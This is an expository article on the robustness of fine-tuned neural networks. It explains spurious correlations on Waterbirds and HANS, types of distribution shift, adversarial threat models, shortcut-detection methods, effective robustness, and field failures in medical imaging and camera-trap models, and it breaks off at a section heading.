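# Robustness of Fine-Tuned Models: Spurious Correlations, Distribution Shift and Adversarial Attacks

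## What does it mean for a fine-tuned model to be robust?

Fine-tuning takes a neural network already trained on a large, general dataset and trains it further on a small dataset for one task. Many specialist image classifiers and nearly all chat models are fine-tuned in some form. A fine-tuned model is robust to the extent that it stays accurate when its inputs change. Researchers mostly study three such changes: a misleading cue in the training data disappears or reverses, the data start coming from a different source, or someone deliberately alters an input to cause an error. A model can score 97% on new data similar to its training data and still do badly under any of these changes, so anyone claiming robustness has to specify both the change and how performance was measured.

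### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A neural network computes its output from an input and many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time (gradient descent) to lower the loss, a number that is high when the outputs are wrong. In pretraining, developers train the network on a very large dataset with a broad objective, such as naming the objects in a million photographs, matching pictures to captions, or predicting the next word of web text. The network learns pretrained features, which are internal representations (in practice, lists of numbers computed from each input) that are useful for many other tasks. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) cites a typical gain, in which pretraining raises the accuracy of a ResNet-50, a standard image network, from 94% to 98% on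 CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

The adapted classifier is $f_{v,B}(x) = v^\top g_B(x)$. The feature extractor $g_B$, with weights $B$, is every layer but the last. The head $v$ is the last layer, which turns features into an answer. Pretraining supplies the starting weights $B_0$, but the head usually starts from random numbers because the new task has its own set of answers.

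Full fine-tuning runs gradient descent on both $v$ and $B$, starting from $B_0$. Linear probing trains only $v$ and keeps $B$ fixed at $B_0$, so the pretrained features don't change.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2021, changes the inside of the network while training far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. It freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and learns two thin matrices, $U$ and $V$, whose product is added to it, giving $W = W_0 + UV^\top$. If $W_0$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million parameters. With eight columns each, $U$ and $V$ have 65,536 in total, about 0.4% as many. Unlike linear probing, LoRA can change the features, but in this example it can change each weight matrix along only eight directions.

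For all of these, the natural baseline for measuring what fine-tuning adds or damages is a zero-shot model, a pretrained model used on a task without any training on that task's data. CLIP, a vision-language model from OpenAI, works this way. It turns images and captions into lists of numbers of the same length, so a user can write one caption per class ("a photo of a waterbird", "a photo of a landbird") and pick the caption whose list is closest to the image's.

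### The Waterbirds dataset

Much of the work on misleading cues uses one small artificial dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The model has to classify each bird as a waterbird (such as a gull, pelican or mallard) or a landbird (any other bird). In the training set, 95% of each type appear on the matching background, while in the test set each type is split evenly between the two backgrounds.

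| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |

*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) gives the training counts, and the supplement to *ExMap* (2024) gives both columns. The counts agree with Sagawa and colleagues, who report a total of 4,795, with 56 in the smallest group, waterbirds on land. However, *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists the same four numbers with the bird types swapped.

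Now take a model that gets 99% of the two large groups right and 50% of the two small ones, no better than a coin toss. The large groups hold 4,555 images and the small ones 240, so its average accuracy on data with the training mixture is

$$\frac{0.99 \times 4555 + 0.50 \times 240}{4795} \approx 96.5\%.$$

Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group it handles worst, is 50%. A classifier that classified birds using only the background would still average 95%, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

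Real models behave much like the invented one. When Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 by standard training, which minimises the average loss over the training set, its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. It had classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, so its training accuracy did not reveal the problem. They also tried standard training with a heavy penalty on large weights (95.7% average, 21.3% worst group) and, separately, with only one pass through the data (93.8% and 6.7%). Across the three runs, average accuracy varied by 3.5 points and worst-group accuracy by 53.

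Averages from different papers also need care, because papers may weight the groups differently. The test set has far more mismatched birds than the training set, so Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the *training* data. The invented model scores 96.5% under that convention, but 74.5% if every test image counts equally. This difference probably explains why Kirichenko and colleagues report an average of 98.1% while Roder and Schweighofer, who count images equally, report 93.6%, though both report 74.9% on the worst group. Counting images equally could not give 98.1%, because with a worst group at 74.9% the average could not exceed about 97.2% even if every other group were perfect.

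Pretraining matters a great deal on this dataset. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained the same network from random weights, worst-group accuracy was 6.9%. But pretraining does not remove the problem, even when the pretrained model is left unchanged. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, compared ways of using one CLIP model on Waterbirds. They also ran a harsher version in which every training bird appears on its matching background.

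| CLIP model | Average, 95% matching | Worst group, 95% matching | Worst group, 100% matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 74.5% | 51.3% | 51.3% |
| Linear probing | 79.8% | 61.6% | 24.5% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 88.8% | 72.6% | 23.8% |

The zero-shot model already has a gap of 23 points between its average and its worst group, so fine-tuning cannot be the only cause. Fine-tuning improves the worst group's score when the training data includes the 240 exceptions, but cuts it to less than half of the zero-shot score without them. SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same family, shows the same reversal. Zero-shot scores vary, though. Roder and Schweighofer measured only 31.5% on the worst group for CLIP, and 70.6% for Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model that they prompted to ignore the background. Differences in weights and prompt wording could account for much of that spread.

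### Core and spurious features

The bird in these pictures is a core feature, a property of the input that determines the correct answer wherever people use the model. The background is a spurious feature, one that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general. A model takes a shortcut when it relies on a spurious feature.

Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds to name the background instead of the bird, which made the bird the misleading cue. The network's accuracy was 91.2% on average and 77.4% on its worst group. In a text example, Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, words such as "never" and "nobody" tend to appear in contradictions. The model's accuracy was 82.5% on average and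 65.7% on its worst group.

Formal definitions of a spurious feature do not quite agree with each other. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) splits the input into a core part $x^c$ and a spurious part $x^s$. Given the answer $y$, the core part has the same distribution in training and testing, and the spurious part does not:

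$$P_{\text{train}}(x^c \mid y) = P_{\text{test}}(x^c \mid y), \qquad P_{\text{train}}(x^s \mid y) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x^s \mid y).$$

Waterbirds fits this exactly, since the chance that a waterbird has water behind it falls from 95% to 50%. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which concerns software for choosing the best algorithm for a problem, uses a different condition. Under it, a feature is spurious if it carries information about the answer beyond what the core feature provides during training, but carries no such additional information in deployment.

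Read literally, the 2026 condition excludes Waterbirds, because the species fully determines the label and the background adds no information, even in training. The condition suits cases where the core evidence is incomplete. Kirichenko and colleagues mention pneumonia-detection networks that relied on hospital-specific metal tokens visible in chest X-rays. If the lungs in an X-ray are ambiguous and one hospital has many more pneumonia patients, the token improves predictions at those hospitals. Even the best possible predictor for the training distribution would use it, and more data from the same hospitals would not change that. On Waterbirds, a perfect classifier that ignores the background exists, but standard training fails to find it.

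### Types of distribution shift

Data are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the fine-tuning data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different one. The joint distribution $P(x,y)$ of inputs $x$ and correct answers $y$ can be factored as $P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$ or as $P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$. The standard types of shift differ in which factor changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $P(x)$ changes while the correct label for any given input stays the same. Kumar and colleagues describe a ResNet-50 that gets 98% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning on it, but 82% on STL, another photo dataset with largely the same classes. A picture of a truck is labeled "truck" in both, so this is close to pure covariate shift.

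In label shift, the frequencies of the answers, $P(y)$, change, but the distribution of inputs for each answer stays the same. Suppose 2% of a clinic's patients have flu in summer and 30% in winter, and in both seasons a certain set of symptoms is ten times as common with flu as without it. A patient with those symptoms has a 17% chance of flu in summer and an 81% chance in winter. A model fine-tuned on summer patients will therefore miss many winter cases.

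Concept shift changes $P(y \mid x)$, so the correct label for the same input can change. For example, if a forum bans an expression it used to allow, a comment containing that expression goes from acceptable to unacceptable. A fixed classifier that reads only the comment cannot label it correctly both before and after the ban, so someone has to supply new labels or the new rule.

Real shifts usually mix more than one type, and the type can depend on what counts as the input. If the input is the whole image, Waterbirds is mainly a covariate shift, because the combinations of bird and background change but the labelling rule does not. If the input is only the background, it looks like a concept shift. The bird is a waterbird in 85% of the training images with a water background (1,057 of 1,241), but in 22% of such test images (642 of 2,897).

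### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within stated limits, to make a model make a mistake. For photographs, a common limit is a change of at most 8 to each colour value on a scale of 0 to 255, which people barely notice. For text, an attacker might replace a few words with synonyms.

A threat model specifies what the attacker can change, what they know and what resources they can use. An attacker with the model's weights can calculate which pixel changes raise the loss fastest. An attacker who sees only the model's answers has to work by trial and error, and may run out of queries. A robustness figure without a threat model is close to meaningless, because an attacker with no limit on changes could replace a gull in a photo with a sparrow, which would make "landbird" the right answer.

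Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered inputs, and robust accuracy is accuracy when an attacker can alter each input within the threat model. The attack success rate is the share of inputs the model originally handled correctly that it gets wrong after the attack. If clean accuracy is 90% and robust accuracy is 45%, the attack success rate is 50%. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound because an attack searches for errors and can miss some, so a better attack algorithm may lower it.

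### Four losses

Each of these failures corresponds to a different quantity. Let $\ell(f(x), y)$ be the loss of model $f$ on one example, $P_g$ the distribution of group $g$, and $A(x)$ the set of altered versions of $x$ that the threat model allows, including $x$ itself.

| Quantity | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution loss | $L_{\text{id}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{id}}}[\ell(f(x),y)]$ | Average loss on new data from the training source |
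| Out-of-distribution loss | $L_{\text{ood}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{ood}}}[\ell(f(x),y)]$ | Average loss on data from a different source |
| Worst-group loss | $L_{\text{wg}} = \max_g \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}[\ell(f(x),y)]$ | Average loss within the group where it is highest |
| Adversarial loss | $L_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{id}}}[\max_{x' \in A(x)} \ell(f(x'),y)]$ | Average loss when each input undergoes its most damaging allowed change |

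If the training distribution is a mixture of groups with shares $\alpha_g$, then $L_{\text{id}} = \sum_g \alpha_g L_g$, where $L_g$ is the average loss within group $g$. Waterbirds on land have a share of 0.012. If a model went from getting all of them right to getting all of them wrong, its in-distribution accuracy would fall by 1.2 percentage points.

A low worst-group loss guarantees a low average loss on any new mixture of the known groups, because for group shares $q_g$ the average $\sum_g q_g L_g$ cannot exceed $\max_g L_g$. Sagawa and colleagues build on this property. The guarantee does not cover conditions outside those groups, such as a bird in a snowstorm. For new conditions, researchers have to measure $L_{\text{ood}}$ directly on benchmark suites of shifted data. They often also measure effective robustness, which is how far accuracy exceeds the level expected from the in-distribution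 score.

In the adversarial loss, the maximum is inside the average, so the attacker chooses a new change for each input, while the inputs still come from the same distribution as in $L_{\text{id}}$. $L_{\text{adv}}$ can never be lower than $L_{\text{id}}$, because the attacker is always allowed to leave the input unchanged. There is no such inequality between $L_{\text{adv}}$ and the worst-group loss. Changing each colour value by 8 steps does not turn a forest into an ocean, so a model could resist every allowed attack on its usual inputs and still rely on the background, while a model that ignored backgrounds could still fail when someone altered a few pixels of the bird.

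Shortcuts and distribution shift are harder to separate, because a shortcut only causes errors when the cue and the answer stop occurring together, which is itself a shift. But a shift can cause errors without a shortcut. The drop from 98% on CIFAR-10 to 82% on STL involved no attacker and no planted cue, and we cannot tell from the two scores alone whether a shortcut was responsible. The three kinds of failure should be treated as separate problems until evidence connects them, so a fix that works on Waterbirds needs separate tests on shifted photographs and against an attacker.

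## How are shortcut and distribution-shift failures measured?

A test set from the same source as the training data contains the same misleading cues in the same proportions, so a model that relies on them can still score well. To expose a shortcut, researchers have to change the data. If they know the cue, they can build a test in which it points to the wrong answer. Otherwise they can search for candidate cues, or collect data from a new source and measure how far accuracy falls.

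### Tests for a known cue

The simplest way to measure these failures is to use a dataset that labels each example with its group as well as its answer, as Waterbirds does. CivilComments-WILDS does this for online comments, which a model must classify as toxic or non-toxic. Annotators recorded which of eight demographic identities each comment mentions. Combining the two answers with the eight identities gives 16 groups. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on about 269,000 of these comments. BERT classified 92.6% correctly on average but only 59.0% in its worst group. RoBERTa, which has almost the same design but had more pretraining, classified 55.7% correctly in its worst group.

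Worst-group accuracy is a noisy measure because the worst group is often small. The Waterbirds test set has 642 waterbirds on land. If a model gets 75% of them right, the standard error from sampling is 1.7 points, so a gap of two points between two methods could easily be due to chance. The measure also tends to slightly underestimate the true value, since it is the lowest of several noisy scores.

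Group labels also take a lot of work, because annotators have to mark the cue in every test example. Challenge sets avoid this work by using examples written so that a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. HANS is a challenge set for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). Thomas McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen published it in 2019 to test models fine-tuned on MNLI, a large collection of such sentence pairs. They suspected these models answered "it follows" whenever the premise contained the words of the hypothesis, so they wrote examples for three versions of that shortcut.

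HANS has two possible answers (the hypothesis follows or it doesn't) and six main categories of examples. The shortcut gives the right answer in three categories and the wrong answer in the other three. A model that always took the shortcut would score 100% on the first three and 0% on the rest. Its overall score would be 50%, the same as guessing, so the categories need separate scores.

### One hundred fine-tuned copies of BERT

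McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, used HANS to measure how much a fine-tuned model's behaviour depends on chance. They fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times, for three epochs each, varying only the classification head's random initial weights and the order of the training examples.

The 100 models performed almost identically on new MNLI examples but differed on HANS. On MNLI, their accuracies all fell between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 test examples and wrong on another 526.

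| Shortcut | Example where it fails | Mean accuracy where it works | Mean accuracy where it fails (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any sentence made from the premise's words follows | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 96% | 28% (5–55%) |
| Any unbroken run of words from the premise follows | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 99% | 5% (1–14%) |
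| Any complete phrase or clause in the premise follows | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 99% | 13% (3–24%) |

The spread was even wider within some subcategories. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, and accuracy on such swaps ranged from 0% to 66%. On passive sentences, like the one in the first row, no model got more than 4% right. So every run learned some shortcuts, while reliance on others varied by chance from run to run.

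Picking the model with the best MNLI score would have revealed almost nothing about which shortcuts it used. The 100 models' scores span only 1.2 points, and with 9,815 test examples, each score has a standard error of about 0.4 points. Small differences between runs may not even hold up on new data from the same source. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs of BERT-base on a paraphrase-detection task, in which the top 15% of runs by validation score were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. Validation scores did help to pick better runs of the larger BERT-large, whose fine-tuning is less stable.

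Variation between runs also makes training methods harder to compare. In the most variable HANS category, the standard deviation between runs was 12 points, so the standard error is about 7 points for an average over three runs and about 4 points for an average over ten. If researchers fine-tune only one model with a new method and one without it, the difference in scores may come mostly from the random seeds.

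McCoy and colleagues suggested that the training loss has many minima that are equally good for MNLI but correspond to different rules. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a finding consistent with this. In 2022, Juneja and colleagues found that, among the same 100 models, those that did well on word-overlap examples and those that failed lie in separate basins of the loss, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

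A developer who wants the run with the fewest shortcuts needs one set of shifted data to choose it and another to measure it, because the best HANS score among 100 runs is partly luck. HANS alone may not be enough. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, RoBERTa scored 74.5% on HANS overall and BERT 52.4%, but BERT did better on the worst group of CivilComments.

### Searching for unknown cues

HANS was built to test for a shortcut its designers already suspected. When nobody has a suspicion, one option is to screen the dataset before training. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) introduces G-AUDIT, a screening method that works for images, text and other data. It takes the examples, their labels and any recorded metadata, such as the scanner or hospital, and gives each attribute two scores. Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the label, and detectability is how easily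 a model could recover the attribute from the input. An attribute that scores high on both is a likely shortcut.

*Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier version for medical images, defines utility as the amount of information that knowing the attribute gives about the label. In information theory this is the mutual information

$$I(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label $Y$, and $H(Y \mid A)$ is what remains once the attribute $A$ is known. In the Waterbirds training set, for example, the uncertainty about the bird type is 0.78 bits and the background removes 0.54 of them. In the test set it removes none. With hundreds of trained models as a check, *Data AUDIT* reports that the screening reliably picked out artefacts that people could barely see but that biased the models.

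This kind of audit can rank only the attributes that someone recorded. It can show that a cue is available, but not that a particular model will use it. Audits of a model's features have this second limitation too. *SHORTKIT-ML* shows that the features of RAD-DINO, a model for chest X-rays, separate male and female patients almost completely. A classifier built on those features could use sex as a shortcut, but the separation alone does not show that it would.

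*SHORTKIT-ML* compares 12 methods for detecting shortcuts in features. On synthetic data without any shortcut, three methods raised false alarms. Requiring at least seven methods to agree removed the false alarms but would have missed the weakest planted shortcut, which only five methods flagged.

Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK, which is for text classifiers, tests whether the model actually depends on the cue. It works as follows:

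1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false, such as a check for the word "never" in the hypothesis.
2. The program runs every pattern on 5,000 training examples. It keeps those that are associated with a particular label in two separate parts of the data.
3. It then looks at examples where the pattern is present but the associated label is wrong. If the classifier predicts that label unusually often there, the pattern goes on to the last step.
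4. A language model edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer, and a second language model checks the edits. UNMASK measures how much the classifier's probability for the associated label changes.

If the original text is $x$, the edited text is $x'$ and the associated label is $y$, the change is

$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x') - p(y \mid x).$$

If removing "never" lowers the probability of "contradiction" from 80% to 65%, then $\Delta p$ is −15 points. UNMASK counts the classifier as relying on the pattern if the average fall is statistically significant and larger than a set minimum (3 points for MNLI).

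UNMASK selected ten patterns in MNLI, including the already known word-overlap and negation cues. A fine-tuned BERT relied on nine of them and a fine-tuned RoBERTa on six. One pattern combined "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. The odds of its associated label were ten times as high with the pattern as without it, but the test didn't find that either model relied on it. So the strength of a correlation in the data doesn't reliably predict whether a model uses it.

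In two sentiment datasets of film reviews, UNMASK tested 13 patterns strongly associated with the label and found that BERT relied on none of them. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because words such as "terrible" are genuine evidence about sentiment. The edits must preserve the sentiment, so they presumably replace one such word with another, which should not change a sensible classifier's answer.

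On CivilComments, UNMASK found patterns covering six of the eight identities without seeing the identity labels, but missed "male" and "female". It can only find cues that fit in a line of code, so it would miss a writing style or a topic. In a manual check, 94 of 100 edits preserved the correct answer. When several patterns occur together, UNMASK usually removes them all, so $\Delta p$ can overstate the effect of any one of them.

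### Natural shifts and accuracy on the line

Researchers can also test a model on data from a new source, without looking for a particular cue. Several standard test sets do this for models trained on ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used to train most image classifiers of the 2010s. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs collected by closely following the original procedure. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions, ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, and ObjectNet contains household objects in odd positions. ImageNet-A contains photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so it is especially hard for that network and closely related networks.

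WILDS is a collection of datasets whose distribution shifts come from actual applications. In FMoW-WILDS, models train on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and classify images from 2016 to 2018, and the score is their accuracy in the region where they perform worst. In iWildCam-WILDS, models identify animals in pictures from camera traps (unattended wildlife cameras) at new locations. In Camelyon17-WILDS, they detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital that supplied no training images.

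A fall in accuracy on such a set is difficult to interpret by itself, because the new images may just be harder. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found a way to estimate what accuracy to expect under a shift. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on the shifted data against its in-distribution accuracy. After they rescaled both axes, the points fell close to a straight line for many shifts. The $R^2$ values below measure how well the line fits, where 1 is a perfect fit.

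| Training data | Shifted test | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 (a re-creation of the test set) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 (another photo dataset) | 456 | 0.995 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW-WILDS | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, models pretrained on ImageNet | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

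The rescaling uses $\Phi$, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which turns any number into a proportion between 0 and 1. Its inverse $\Phi^{-1}$ spreads out accuracies near 0% and 100%, where equal differences in percentage points are harder to achieve. The line predicts a shifted accuracy of

$$\beta(\text{acc}_{\text{id}}) = \Phi\big(a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{id}}) + b\big),$$

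where $a$ and $b$ are the slope and intercept of the line fitted to a set of reference models. Effective robustness is the measured shifted accuracy minus this prediction:

$$\rho = \text{acc}_{\text{ood}} - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{id}}).$$

Suppose that for some shift $a = 1$ and $b = -0.5$. Model A has 85% accuracy in-distribution. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.85) = 1.036$, the line predicts $\Phi(0.536)$, or 70.4%, on the shifted data. If model A gets 76% there, its effective robustness is +5.6 points. Model B has 92% accuracy in-distribution, so the line predicts 81.7% on the shifted data. If it gets 80%, its effective robustness is −1.7 points. Model B is still better to deploy on the shifted data, but model A's training method is more interesting to researchers because it might also raise a stronger model's accuracy above the line.

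Most ordinary changes to training only move a model along the line. In the test with CIFAR-10.2, Miller and colleagues varied model size, regularisation, optimisation settings, the number of training steps and the share of the training data used, from 1% to 80%. The same line fitted throughout, with an $R^2$ of 0.99. ImageNet-pretrained models fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or FMoW-WILDS followed the same lines as models trained from scratch. So if a fine-tuned ResNet-50 loses accuracy between CIFAR-10 and STL, we would need to compare it with the line for that shift before calling it unusually fragile.

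This is compatible with the results for the 100 copies of BERT, because those models were all within 1.2 points of each other on MNLI. A line fitted to models of widely varying quality can have an $R^2$ close to 1 and still be useless for ranking models that are nearly tied.

### Where the line breaks down

Camelyon17 is the clearest exception among the image datasets. Models trained from scratch with about 95% accuracy on the original hospitals scored anywhere from 50% (chance) to 95% at the new one. The variation remained when Miller and colleagues averaged ten runs of each model. Strong data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) reduced but did not eliminate the spread, and pretraining on ImageNet did not make the relationship between the two accuracies more linear.

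The relationship was also weak for CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise and for a different split of the iWildCam data. Miller and colleagues partly explain the noise result with a simple mathematical model of the data, in which the correlation depends on how a shift changes the data's covariance. On the standard iWildCam split, pretrained models followed a different line from models trained from scratch, so a model's effective robustness there depends on which line is the reference. In Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds runs, models with similar average accuracy differed greatly in worst-group accuracy.

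Subtracting a predicted accuracy is meaningless if the reference models' accuracies don't follow a line. A claim about effective robustness should therefore come with the reference models, the quality of the fit and the usual scatter around it. A gain of 2 points is impressive if other models stay within half a point of the line, but not if they scatter by 20 points.

### Are the ImageNet tests still out-of-distribution?

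The ImageNet variants are shifts relative to ImageNet, but many current image models are trained on hundreds of millions of web images, which include many sketches and cartoons. In OpenAI's 2021 paper on CLIP, the zero-shot model and a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet both scored 76.2% on ImageNet. CLIP scored 70.1% on ImageNet-V2 and 88.9% on ImageNet-R, while the ResNet scored 64.3% and 37.7%. Because the two models have the same ImageNet accuracy, any line that predicts shifted accuracy from ImageNet accuracy would give the same prediction for both, so CLIP's advantage in effective robustness on ImageNet-R is 51 points. It is less clear whether CLIP had to generalise to anything new to gain that advantage.

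In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested whether CLIP's advantage under distribution shift comes from near-copies of test images in its training data. They took LAION, a public web dataset, and removed images too similar to the test images, so that the remaining data was no more similar to the tests than ImageNet's training set is. CLIP models trained on this reduced dataset did worse on some tests, but their overall accuracy stayed high. Near-copies therefore cannot explain most of CLIP's advantage.

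However, removing the closest matches still leaves many other drawings in the training data. In a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed whole styles, for example by training CLIP only on natural photographs and testing it on renditions. They concluded that a significant portion of CLIP's performance came from having seen images in the test style. I think the two results are compatible, since a model can learn what a drawn dog looks like from drawings quite unlike the ones in the test.

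In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) questioned the use of ImageNet accuracy as the baseline. It is an in-distribution score for a model trained on ImageNet, but not for one trained on web data. When they predicted accuracy under distribution shift from accuracy on several test sets that together covered the training data of all the models, the advantage of CLIP-like models shrank.

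These test sets are still out-of-distribution relative to the fine-tuning data. If a developer fine-tunes CLIP on ImageNet photographs and its accuracy on sketches falls, the test has measured how much of its earlier ability the model lost. That loss is worth measuring, but it doesn't show how the model handles a kind of image it has never seen. When the pretraining data is secret, outsiders cannot easily tell which of the two they are measuring.

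### Do the failures occur in the field?

Some of the early evidence came from medical imaging. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions. In three of five comparisons, their models did significantly worse on X-rays from an outside hospital than on new ones from the hospitals that supplied the training data. About 34% of the X-rays from one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% at another. Using only the hospital to rank the combined X-rays from those two gave an AUC of 0.86. The AUC is the probability that a random X-ray with pneumonia ranks above a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

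Performance can also fall between datasets from the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of X-rays from one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the set it was developed from and 0.67 on the other, whose collection period ran eleven months longer.

*Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2026, is the largest recent study of shortcuts in pathology. Dawood and colleagues used more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers to examine models that predict a tumour's mutations and other molecular traits (biomarkers) from microscope images. Many of these traits occur together. For example, BRAF gene mutations often accompany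 microsatellite instability (MSI), a sign of faulty DNA repair, so a model can predict BRAF mutations fairly well by detecting MSI.

An invented example shows how well a shortcut can score. Of 1,000 tumours, 200 have MSI. BRAF mutations occur in 100 of those 200 and in 40 of the other 800. A model that predicts a mutation whenever it detects MSI is right 86% of the time and has an AUC of 0.80. But within each group, with or without MSI, it makes the same prediction for every tumour, so its AUC is 0.5.

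Dawood and colleagues checked real models this way and found that accuracy fell substantially when they looked only at high-grade breast cancers or only at MSI-positive tumours, according to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*. For some biomarkers the models scored just over 80%, but tumour grade alone, which pathologists already record, scored around 75%, so much of the models' score was available without any image model. The fall within subgroups is strong evidence of shortcuts but not proof, since tumours of the same grade look more alike and could also be harder for a model that uses no shortcuts. The university's account gives no details of how the models were trained, so it supports a conclusion about pathology models in general but not about fine-tuning in particular.

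Some of the accuracy lost at new hospitals may also come from the labels. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, notes that laboratories determine MSI status with several tests, which sometimes disagree. If two hospitals use different tests, a model can be less accurate at the second one even if it analyzes the tissue equally well.

O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) argue in *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* that benchmark scores are a poor basis for claims about how a model will do elsewhere. The paper is a perspective article in *PLOS Biology* and has no new experiments. Its most striking example is a model that identifies animals in camera-trap pictures, whose accuracy fell from about 97% to as low as 36%.

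Tabak, Norouzzadeh and colleagues (2020) report that figure in *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms*. They trained a ResNet-18 on 2.7 million images from 18 studies in the United States. They don't mention pretraining, so the model probably wasn't fine-tuned. It scored 96.8% on images held out at random from the same studies, and 91.3% (Saskatchewan), 56.2%, 50.7% and 36.3% (Missouri) on four outside datasets. A second model, which only detected whether an image contained an animal, scored between 90.6% and 94.1% on datasets from South Africa, Tanzania and New Zealand. The 36% figure was the worst of these seven outside results, and the easier task transferred well even between continents.

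O'Shea-Wheller and Murray go further and suggest that most, if not all, current measures of transferability are severely misleading outside narrow settings. Miller and colleagues' results count against such a broad claim, because in-distribution scores ranked models well under several natural shifts. But the scores did not rank models well on tissue from a new hospital, and a user cannot infer the accuracy to expect at a new site from even a reliable ranking. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray's advice to test a model on data from the place where it will be used seems right for estimating that accuracy.

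Alsini (2026), in *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop*, reviewed 201 studies of AI for camera traps and found that only 62% tested a model beyond its training data, a share that has not risen since 2020. In Alsini's comparison, the losses ranged from about six points for a global classifier fine-tuned on local data to nearly seventy for a vision-language model moved to another continent.

Much of the loss came from the background. Because a camera trap never moves, a model can learn the scenery behind the animals, and one system's accuracy rose from 57% to 95% when researchers isolated the animal from the background. Careless test splits can hide this problem entirely. One detector scored 96% on a test set that overlapped with its training data, but 26% in the field. Alsini found that a few hundred labelled local images per species were often enough to recover most of the lost accuracy.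 A user would need about the same number to detect the loss.

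## Why does a fine-tuned model rely on spurious features?

Standard training lowers the average loss, and any feature that predicts the label helps, whether or not it determines the label. This explains why a model relies on an image's background when the background is the best evidence it has. When the pretrained features contain better evidence and the fine-tuned model still uses the background, the cause is sometimes gradient descent and sometimes a shortcut left over from pretraining.

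### A worked example with two cues

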